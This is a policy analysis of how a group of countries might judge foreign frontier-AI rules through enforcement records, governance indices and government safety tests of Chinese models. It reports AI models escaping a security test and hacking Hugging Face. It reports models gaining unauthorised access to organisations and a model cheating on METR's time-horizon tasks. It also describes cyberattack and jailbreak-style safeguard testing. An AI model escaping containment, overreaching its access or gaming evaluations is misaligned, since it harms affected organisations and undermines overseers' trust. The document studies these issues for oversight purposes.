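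A club that aims to prevent arbitrage in frontier safety should probably give more weight to the hazards a regime covers than to its power to refuse a release. That power protects the club's residents only if officials use it against models that pose those hazards, and the published Chinese rules give them little reason to. On the available evidence, the filing procedure is a strong substitute for a Western licence to launch a public chatbot but a weak one for a dangerous-capability test. If the club sets a minimum for each duty, it could accept the filing as official approval before release and still ask for separate evidence about weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and internal models.

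China could supply much of that evidence without revealing secrets. The CAC could state how many of its examiners' questions, if any, are about weapons, how many services it has refused, and how many of those refusals involved dangerous capabilities. It could also let a foreign expert watch an examination. Even one documented refusal of a model because of what it could do in a laboratory would be more useful to a club than many more filings.

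## Enforcement records

An enforcement record, the history of what a regulator has demanded, ordered and punished, is the most direct evidence of whether a government applies its law. It would include the refusals that China doesn't publish. The records for frontier AI safety are very short and mostly concern other problems.

### The EU's first four months

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises procedural rules that followed on 10 August. They cover how developers must give officials access to a model, how the Commission opens and closes a case, and how a developer can answer preliminary findings.

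Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the press had reported the requests by then.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission questioned some developers of the most advanced models about safety. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Mondaq adds that these companies had not published the required summaries of their training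 data or taken part in informal talks.

Many news reports merged the two sets of requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says Chinese companies were among them. If Euractiv and Mondaq are right, the figure of 30 mostly measures copyright enforcement, and it is unclear whether any Chinese developer had to answer a question about safety.

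These were also mild measures. The Commission headed the letters "Simple request for information", and according to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request risks a fine only after the Commission sends another. A request does not mean the company has broken the law.

The Commission next dealt with actual incidents. In July, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which the Office found insufficient. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel about losses of control.

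On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had since changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that the Commission sometimes learned of incidents from the press.

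Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation. Virkkunen used the word more narrowly in November, when she said the Commission could still open investigations. By early December, no fine, corrective order or formal proceeding against a developer under these rules appears to have become public.

The Commission may lack the power to punish the incidents that prompted its questions. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts models still in testing. A Commission official replied, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Act doesn't apply during tests but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This seems sensible, since a model that hacks a company does the same damage whether or not its developer has released it. But a court might disagree, and until one rules, a club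 can't be sure that the EU's incident duties cover incidents like these.

### The United States, South Korea and China

California's SB 53 is the only state frontier safety law already in force, and the state's attorney general does not appear to have announced a case under it. Virkkunen told ECO and other Portuguese media that several American states were investigating the summer's incidents, but ECO's report doesn't identify the states or the laws involved. Better evidence should be available from 2027, when SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to begin publishing an anonymised annual summary of incident reports.

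Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026) that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, so it can pursue a company that misleads customers about how safe its model is, but no federal statute sets a safety standard for frontier models. A developer that disclosed weak safeguards might therefore have little to fear from a deception case.

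South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute to assess and reduce risks and to prepare for accidents. To give companies time to adapt, the science ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year and would open fact-finding investigations during that time only in exceptional cases, such as a death. The absence of fines in 2026 therefore results from this policy and can't be used to judge how well Korean developers behave. Once fines begin, they will be small, at no more than 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem.

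China reports by far the largest enforcement numbers. In June 2025 its internet regulator, the CAC, announced the first results of a campaign against the misuse of AI. It had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and about 3,700 accounts, and had removed over 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included apps that digitally undress people, tools that clone faces and voices without consent, content without the required AI labels, and chatbots whose providers had skipped the filing procedure. The CAC did not say how many products fell under each ground. The action against unfiled chatbots is relevant to a club because it shows that the CAC enforces the approval requirement. None of the stated grounds was that a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

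### Sorting the record by subject

A club should separate these actions by the duty that the regulator was enforcing before it counts anything.

| | Frontier safety duties | Privacy, content, copyright, consumer or competition law |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Safety requests to leading developers, then questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | Copyright requests to more than 30 companies, requests about "nudification" apps, and €890 million in fines on Google |
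| United States | No known case under SB 53; state investigations on unspecified grounds | FTC inquiry |
| China | None known | Action against more than 3,500 AI products |
| South Korea | No fines during the grace period | No fines under the AI Basic Act during the same period |

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The fines show that the Commission is willing to penalise a large American company, which is some evidence about how it might treat a frontier developer, but they don't show that its staff can recognise a dangerous model.

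The EU has acted against harmful content too. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes a ban that began to apply on 2 December. The same day, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps. A company that breaks the ban can be fined 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking a frontier safety duty.

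Regulators probably start with content and privacy for practical reasons. They can see an illegal image and identify its victim, whereas a developer's failure to test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons has no victim unless something goes badly wrong. A club that counted all AI enforcement together would therefore give most of the credit for content and privacy cases, which are the least useful evidence about frontier safety.

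### Why the number of fines misleads

Even a count limited to frontier safety would be hard to read. The number of fines that a regulator can be expected to impose is

fines = violations × chance of detection × chance of sanction

Suppose developers in one country commit 20 violations a year. The regulator detects a fifth of them and fines half of those it detects, so each violation has a 10 per cent chance of being fined. In a second country, developers commit two violations a year, and the regulator always detects and fines them. Both regulators impose two fines a year, but the first leaves eighteen violations unpunished.

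The number of fines can also rise as safety improves. If the first regulator hires better investigators, it might detect 80 per cent of violations. If developers respond by cutting violations from 20 to 15, the regulator will impose 15 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 6 fines. Someone who looked only at the fines would think compliance had become three times worse.

A total of zero fines is no easier to interpret, since it could mean that every developer complies or that nobody checks. If developers commit five violations in a year and each has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a fine, there is a 59 per cent chance of no fines that year. Since only a handful of companies build frontier models, most countries will have totals so low that luck explains much of the difference between them.

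A government that wanted access to a club could easily improve its count of enforcement actions by fining small companies for late paperwork or splitting one case into several. It could also pursue foreign developers and leave its own alone. The club should therefore check where the punished companies come from, because arbitrage depends on how a country treats the developers based there. The EU has so far shown little about how it treats its own. The two companies it has publicly questioned about incidents are both American, and Mistral, the leading French developer, did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request.

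### Evidence that tells the cases apart

A club needs evidence about detection to distinguish the country with 20 violations from the one with two. Random inspections are the best source. Suppose each country releases 40 models a year, no model involves more than one violation, and inspectors thoroughly examine ten models chosen at random. On average, they would find five violations a year in the first country and one every two years in the second. Inspections that follow complaints can't support this calculation, because the complaints determine which models are inspected. Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator could also inspect them all.

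Staff numbers and budgets limit how much a regulator can check. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe counts 40 people working on AI safety among the AI Office's 140 staff. CSIS estimates that the EU's duties cover about eighteen models, which would give the unit two people per model. That may be enough to read reports, but it seems low for testing every model independently. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure environments to run its own tests. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels could considerably raise the chance of detecting violations if employees use them.

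Corrective orders are often better evidence than fines. Requiring a developer to fix its security before release can prevent harm, while a fine usually comes after the harm. The club should ask what the order required and whether anyone checked that the developer complied. The European Commission can get access to a model, including its source code, so it could base a future order on more than the developer's own account.

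The time between an incident and the regulator's response is fairly easy to measure. The Commission sent its first safety requests 22 days after gaining its powers, but took 96 days, until 6 November, to ask how many incidents there had been and where. A regulator could have good reasons to take that long, such as reading the first replies, and informal contact began earlier. Still, three months is a long time when developers release new models every few weeks.

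Outsiders can check what a regulator was enforcing if it publishes its reasons. Published reasons would show whether the CAC removed a chatbot for a missing filing, a political answer or a dangerous capability. The EU has published little about individual cases. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the AI Office briefed an advisory forum on its enforcement on 16 November. Such a briefing is useful but does not replace a reasoned decision. Regulators have to protect trade secrets and the details of security flaws, but they could publish shortened decisions that leave these out.

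A club that relies on such evidence should avoid punishing regulators for candour. Virkkunen's admission that the Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers is evidence of weak detection, but a regulator that said nothing might have missed far more.

### Regimes too young to have a record

One objection to judging regimes by their enforcement records is that new regimes have had no time to build one. The EU's fining powers are four months old, SB 53 is eleven months old, and South Korea has suspended its fines. A club that required several years of enforcement would have to reject all of them, and its own founders would probably not qualify either.

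The club could instead grant provisional recognition. It would admit a country for a limited time because of its laws, powers and staff, and set a date for reviewing what the regulator had done with them. The EU's two-year concession to existing emissions verifiers under CBAM is similar. For a two-year trial, an AI club might require the regulator to:

- inspect every frontier developer in the country at least once
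- open an inquiry within 30 days of a reported serious incident
- publish its reasons whenever it issues an order, imposes a fine or closes a case
- have the power to impose fines for at least the second year

None of these conditions requires a minimum number of fines, and the regulator can meet most of them even if nothing goes wrong, which matters because serious incidents may be rare. If they happen at random about once every two years, there is a 37 per cent chance that the trial passes without one. The last condition deals with grace periods like South Korea's, since a review in 2026 would have found no fines however good or bad the regulator was.

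Provisional recognition risks becoming permanent. After two years, companies in the club will have built products on the newcomer's models, and the newcomer's government will threaten to retaliate if it loses access. Members may then accept a poor enforcement record to avoid disruption. A weak regulator could also stay idle for most of the trial and open a few showy cases just before the review.

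It would help for recognition to expire unless members vote to renew it, because supporters of a weak regime would then have to win a vote. Unannounced checks during the trial would make a late burst of activity less convincing. The club could also begin with benefits it can withdraw. Members can cut off access to a model that runs on its developer's servers, but they can't retrieve shipped chips or downloaded model weights. A country on trial could therefore sell online services to the club's members from the start and wait for the chips until after its review.

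## Governance indices

Reading one country's laws and enforcement record closely can take weeks, and a club might have to judge dozens of countries. Several organisations already publish governance indices covering that many. If one of these indices measured how strict a regime is about frontier safety, the club could start from its scores.

Most of the well-known indices measure something other than the strength of a country's AI safety rules. Puerta Pereira reviews nine of them in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*. Some measure how far a country develops and uses AI, others assess whether its policies respect rights and democratic values, and a few do both. A demanding safety law would presumably lower a country's score from the consultancy Oxford Insights, which grades how ready governments are to use AI in public services. Its indicators of "innovation capacity" include the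 time companies spend dealing with government regulations.

### How an index turns laws into a score

The AI Governance International Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) comes closer because it covers laws and regulators. A Beijing team led by Zeng Yi produces it. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 countries and put the United States first with 72.3 points out of 100 and China second with 68.5. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covered 40 countries and put China first and the United States second.

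Researchers build an index like this by choosing a set of indicators and coding them, which means turning each fact into a number. In the 2025 edition, a country got 100 points on one indicator if it had a comprehensive AI law in force, 50 if it had only a draft or a law not yet in force, and 0 if it had neither. South Korea got 50 because its AI Basic Act was not yet in force. The law had to be specifically for governing or developing AI, so a law that only promoted the industry could apparently get the same 100 points as one that required safety tests.

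Quantities such as patents or data centres need rescaling before anyone can combine them. AGILE's basic formula is

score = 50 + 25 × (country's value − average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a country has 60 data centres, the average across countries is 40 and the standard deviation is 20. Its score is 75. If other countries build more and the average rises to 60, its score falls to 50, even though it still has 60 data centres. The scores for laws don't appear to be rescaled this way, but they are averaged with scores that are. A club that wants a fixed minimum standard would have trouble using the overall score.

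When a figure is missing, the AGILE team takes last year's figure, if it has one, and adjusts it by the average growth across all countries. Otherwise it fills the gap with the average of the country's related scores. A country that scores 80 and 60 on two indicators and has no data for a third gets 70 for the third, and therefore 70 overall. If its true score on the third was 20, the average should have been about 53. A government can therefore raise its score by not publishing a figure on which it does poorly. This probably affects surveys and statistics more than laws, because a country without a law gets zero for it.

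The last step is aggregation. The AGILE team averages the indicators into 17 dimensions, the dimensions into four pillars, and the pillars into a total. Equal weights are still a choice of weights. The pillars are:

- *development level*, which covers AI research, infrastructure and industry
- *governance environment*, which combines recorded AI incidents (these lower the score) with the general quality of government
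- *governance instruments*, such as strategies, regulators, standards and laws
- *governance effectiveness*, which includes public trust in AI, women's share of AI research, and how many models and datasets a country's developers release openly

A country's level of AI development makes up a quarter of its AGILE score. In 2025, development scores ranged from 9.2 to 94.2, which makes a difference of 21 points in the total score, while only 10 points separate AGILE's bottom tier from its top tier. High-income countries averaged about 55 points in total and other countries about 45, and development accounts for 6 points of that gap.

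Legislation counts for much less, because it is one of seven dimensions in its pillar and can contribute at most 3.6 points out of 100. Zeng and colleagues say the United States fell to second place mainly because its approach to AI legislation had become more lenient, and they mention the repeal of President Biden's executive order. But the United States had led China by 3.8 points in the first edition, so even losing every point for legislation would not have closed the gap. Changes in data, indicators and countries between the two editions probably mattered too.

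The openness indicators can even work against frontier safety. A developer that published the weights of a dangerous model might raise its country's score.

AGILE may still be a good index for its own purpose. Its design principle is that "the level of governance should match the level of development", and Zeng and colleagues want to avoid both excessive rules and uncontrolled development. By that standard, a country with no frontier developers needs little law on frontier AI. That may be sensible advice for the country's government, but a club worried about regulatory arbitrage needs to know what would happen if a developer moved there.

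The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which comes from the same framework, covers 40 countries and grades their safety institutions, rules, research and preparation for existential risks, among other things. The United States, the United Kingdom and China took the top three places, according to Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally 11th globally AI safety*. But most of the "AI-related safety laws" that the index counted were mainly about cybersecurity and information security.

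### An assessment without totals

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report avoids several of these problems. It assesses 24 countries and, unlike AGILE, leaves out the size of their AI industries. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to grade it on 22 indicators. Laws and institutions counted only if they existed by 31 August 2026, and official actions, such as investigations, counted only if they took place between January 2024 and that date.

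Each indicator has five tiers, S, A, B, C and D, with S the highest. A written rule sets out which answers a country needs for each tier. The researchers chose not to add the grades up into country totals, and they warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Leaving out totals meant they did not have to choose weights. It also lets a club look up only the indicators it cares about.

The table shows the share of all gradings in the top two tiers, which the report calls "relatively stable arrangements". The last column gives each dimension's weakest indicator and how many of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers on it.

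| Dimension | Gradings in Tier S or A | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and oversight for the government's own use of AI (7) |
| Risk monitoring and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Sharing risk information across borders (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting (6) |
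| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Countries evidently find it easier to set standards, where 16 of the 24 reach the top two tiers, than to collect accident reports or restrict a risky system. The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which a South African organisation produces from a human rights perspective, compared 135 countries and points to a similar pattern. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* says that laws, strategies and international commitments are spreading faster than the institutions and tools to enforce them. Because the two teams had different aims, their agreement is fairly good evidence of a general gap between law and practice, but it doesn't show how wide the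 gap is in a particular country, which a club would need to know.

A "no" in the World Internet Conference's data means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they listed. They acknowledge this and note that governments differ in how much they publish. Counting missing evidence as a "no" is the opposite of how AGILE fills gaps. The country with scores of 80 and 60 would get zero for the missing item and an average of 47. This method gives governments a reason to publish, but it penalises a regulator that works without publicity or has a poor website. To reach Tier A for incident reporting, for example, a country needs a reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of a specific incident that officials received or handled. If a regulator received ten serious reports and published nothing about them, its country would get at most Tier B.

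A club should also consider who made the assessment. Most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions, and China is one of the countries assessed. Because Zeng had a role in both projects, agreement between this assessment and AGILE wouldn't be independent confirmation. AGILE also received Chinese government funding. But Chinese researchers don't always favour China. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes a governance index hosted at Fudan University that put the United States first and China second in July 2026. The World Internet Conference's written rules are a better safeguard than anyone's nationality, because an outsider with the same documents can check each answer.

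### How a labelling rule earns Tier A

Under those written rules, a high grade can also mean little for frontier safety. To reach Tier A on the laws and policies indicator, a country needs at least one of six kinds of AI-specific rule. Since 2024, one of its authorities must also have investigated a specific AI product, called in a company over it, or issued a decision about it.

Suppose country X requires labels on AI-generated videos and has no other AI law. Its data protection authority opens an inquiry into how a chatbot handles personal data. The labeling requirement satisfies the first condition and the inquiry satisfies the second, so X gets Tier A even though nobody there has to test a model for dangerous capabilities, secure its weights or report an accident.

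X may not even need the labelling rule. The six kinds of rule include laws that impose no obligations and a dedicated AI bill the government has submitted to the legislature. X could therefore earn Tier A with one inquiry and a bill that never passes.

Country Y has a law in force that requires independent tests of every frontier model and lets officials block a release. Y has had no reason to investigate anyone yet. It meets the first condition but not the second, so it gets Tier B, one grade below X.

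The assessors reasonably asked for action as well as law, since a rule that nobody applies may be worthless. But the rule and the action don't have to concern the same danger, and even Tier S doesn't guarantee any frontier testing. Among other things, it requires binding duties on "general-purpose, generative or frontier" models, and chatbot content rules like China's would satisfy that requirement. This breadth suits an assessment that also covers fraud and deepfakes.

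The indicator for adversarial testing has a different weakness. A country can reach Tier A if its institutions have published both results of attempts to break a model's safeguards and evaluations of complete AI systems, and company reports count. A country with one careful developer and no testing law could therefore get the same grade as one that requires every developer to test, even though a careless new developer in the first country would have no duty to test.

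### A different set of values

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research organisation in Washington, grades countries on how well their AI policies fit democratic values. It asks twelve questions about each country and gives 1 point for "yes", half a point for "partly" and 0 for "no", for a maximum score of 12. CAIDP researchers explain in *US delegation heads to India AI summit intent on domination* (Tech Policy Press) that they look for public participation, independent oversight, accountability and protection of fundamental rights, and do not try to rank technological capacity.

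The results for the two leading AI countries look very different from AGILE's. The figures for CAIDP's 2026 edition, which covers 90 countries, come from a presentation by CAIDP's founder, Rotenberg.

| Index | What it mainly grades | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE 2024 | AI development and governance | 1st of 14 | 2nd of 14 |
| Global Index for AI Safety 2025 | Safety institutions, rules and research | 1st of 40 | 3rd of 40 |
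| AGILE 2025 | AI development and governance | 2nd of 40 | 1st of 40 |
| CAIDP 2026 | Democratic values | Tier III of five | Tier IV of five |

CAIDP's top tier in 2026 consists of Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The UK has no frontier AI statute, so a place in this tier isn't evidence that a country has one. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) named South Korea among the leaders, but the country is missing from Rotenberg's list of the top tier for 2026, the year its AI Basic Act took effect. There may be good reasons for this that are unrelated to the Act.

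A club could justify making democratic values a condition of membership, as Amodei's coalition would, but it should say so openly and judge safety separately. If the club used CAIDP's grade to measure safety, it would admit countries based on their courts and public consultations without checking whether anyone there tests frontier models.

### Do the scores predict anything?

If an index of strictness is useful, developers in high-scoring countries should have fewer serious accidents for the same amount of activity, or at least test their models more thoroughly. The published methods of AGILE and the World Internet Conference explain how the researchers collected and checked their data, but neither describes comparing scores with later accidents or developers' behavior. AGILE's main outside comparison is with income per head, which tends to rise with the score. Other researchers may have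 better tested whether the scores predict safety.

Testing AGILE scores against recorded incidents would be hard. The index already subtracts points for those incidents, so the comparison would be partly circular. Incident records also depend on journalists and on how many people use AI. The first AGILE edition reported that documented incidents rose twelvefold in 2023, and the next reported that they roughly doubled in 2024. AI is unlikely to have become twelve times as harmful in a year, so some of the increase probably came from wider use and greater attention. Countries with a free press and a large AI industry will tend to look worse on such records, whatever their rules.

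There are also too few countries with frontier developers to test an index reliably against safety records. Suppose there are four, and an index ranks them in exactly the order of their safety records. A random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing the same. Ties and poor data would weaken the evidence further.

Testing an index against developers' conduct might work better, because researchers could observe conduct every year without waiting for a disaster. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier model developers rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability don't exist. Researchers would probably have to collect much of the evidence themselves.

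A club could check whether indices that claim to measure the same thing agree. Levy Yeyati (2025) compared leading indices of AI readiness and found that they diverged and were conceptually inconsistent. He argues that they reward formal strategies and patents and overlook what countries do in practice, which puts Latin America at a particular disadvantage. His subject is readiness to use AI, but an index of safety rules could have the same bias and overrate a government that has published a strategy but not yet trained inspectors, which takes much longer.

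A club could test how reliable the grades are by giving two teams the same documents for five countries and having them answer the World Internet Conference's questions separately. If the teams often disagreed on whether a rule counts as a duty on frontier models, the grades would be too unreliable for any serious use. If they agreed, the club would know that the answers were repeatable, but not whether they were related to safety.

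### Using an index as a first screen

The best argument for indices is that they cost little and apply the same questions to every country. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) describes AGILE as a useful "comparative snapshot" of where laws, institutions and safeguards are developing and where they are not. A small secretariat could use such a snapshot to decide which regimes to study first. Common questions also make it harder to examine a rival in detail while approving an ally with little scrutiny.

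For this purpose the individual answers are more useful than the grades. The World Internet Conference's researchers answered 3,120 questions across the 24 countries, and for each answer they recorded the document, its date and its web address. A club interested in frontier safety could start with six of the questions:

- Are binding duties in force for general-purpose, generative or frontier models?
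- Must some AI systems pass an independent or official assessment before use?
- Is there a procedure for suspending or withdrawing a system?
- Has an authority suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024?
- Does the law require developers or others to report AI incidents?
- Do the reports have to cover near misses?

That leaves 144 answers to check. If an answer is "yes", the club's staff should read the law, because the EU's duties for the most capable models and China's rules for chatbots would both produce a "yes" to the first question. If it is "no", they should ask the government for evidence before drawing a conclusion, and a government marked down unfairly will usually be glad to supply it.

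The answers also go out of date quickly. The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November, after the cut-off, and New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect only in January. The club would have to update the answers itself and do the whole assessment from scratch for any country outside the 24.

The club should not let an index decide who gets access. Governments would then do whatever raised their grade with the least effort, and they might pressure the people who produce the index, as happened in the scandal over the World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings. A government that wanted Tier A for its laws could introduce a bill and open one inquiry within a few months. It would gain much less from doing so if the grade only determined which laws the club's staff read next.

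## Safety test results

A club could test foreign AI models instead of assessing foreign laws and regulators. Its staff would test whether a Chinese model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, then admit or refuse the model based on the result. They wouldn't have to decide whether China's filing procedure matches a Western licence.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 commentary by a former State Department official, proposes that the US government test Chinese models, publish the results, develop standards that both American and foreign models could pass, and then restrict models based on that evidence. It also calls for Washington to weaken China's AI developers. That goal would give Beijing little reason to trust the tests.

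### Capability and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when somebody tries to get the most out of it. A safeguard test measures how reliably the model or the filters around it refuse dangerous requests and withstand attempts to get round the refusal. In a dangerous field, a higher capability score indicates more risk and a higher safeguard score indicates less, so averaging them makes no sense.

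A club needs to test both capability and safeguards. It makes sense to test capability first and require safeguards wherever a model could do serious harm. If the club tested only capability, a country with no safety rules would score well simply because its developers were mediocre and their models too weak to do much harm. Testing only safeguards would penalise a weak model for agreeing to help with attacks that it can't carry out.

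The second step is worth much less for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing. A club would have to judge a model like that mainly on its capability, ideally measured after removing its safeguards.

### American and British tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models since early 2025. Its latest full report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American models without their system-level safeguards, the filters that developers add around a model. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

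| Capability test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacking known flaws in browser software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming test) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

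GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 36 points on one programming test and by 6 on the other. CAISI combines such results into one scale, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model 400 points stronger should solve about 91 per cent. On this scale, GLM-5.2 roughly matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in cyber skills.

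CAISI ran the safeguard tests on the American models as released to the public, including their filters. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. Automated attempts to hijack it succeeded sooner than they did against the American models, but later than against other open-weight models.

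The test set-up partly explains these gaps. CAISI added no filters to the Chinese models because someone who downloaded one would not have any. That is the right way to test a downloaded model, but it shows little about Z.ai's own online service, where CAISI acknowledges the results might differ. A club would have to test that service separately to judge it.

Developers dispute the size of the capability gap more than its existence. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two recent versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that could not have been in its training data. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI also put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own estimate, in a technical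 paper quoted by CFR, is three to six months. These disagreements are about capability, and a smaller gap would make safeguards more important.

CAISI ran the next test with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from Moonshot AI, another Beijing company. The testers told the model to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, it gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

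Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, a club that bars any model that completes the attack even once in ten attempts would have a 35 per cent chance of admitting Kimi K3. The simulated network also had no defenders, so a success there shows only that the model could attack a small and badly protected company.

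Results like these may become scarcer. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, now renamed, had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Just Security describes Kimi K3 as the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from UK AISI, which until this year had published work only on American systems.

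### Joint testing

If each member of a club ran its own tests, the results would soon conflict. Ten governments and official bodies have been working on this problem through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not one of the members, which UK AISI (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

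NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise in which members, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, tested AI agents together. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The aim was to find better shared ways of testing agents, not to grade developers or countries. The exercise is evidence that governments can cooperate on testing methods.

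In February 2026 the members announced a consensus on automated evaluations, which score a model's answers without a human judging each one. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) summarises it as principles on objectives, transparency and reproducibility. CAISI (2026) called the consensus preliminary. The members left open how to test whole AI systems as well as models, and what information to share. Both questions matter to a club, because a downloaded model and an online service with filters are different systems, which was the problem with GLM-5.2, and because a foreign government can't check a result if the testers withhold how they got it.

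The network followed up in July with detailed guidance. NAAIMES's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust a result. Such guidance makes scores easier to compare, but a club would still have to choose the score at which a model becomes unacceptable, which is a political decision about risk.

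### How far method moves a score

Two careful testers can get very different scores from the same model. In June 2026 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here broadly means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended.

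R&D World reports three estimates of Sol's horizon, which differ in how METR treated cheating. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, gave about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave over 270 hours, and excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If a club had barred models with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have passed under the first rule and failed under the other two. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post because METR had seen confidential information.

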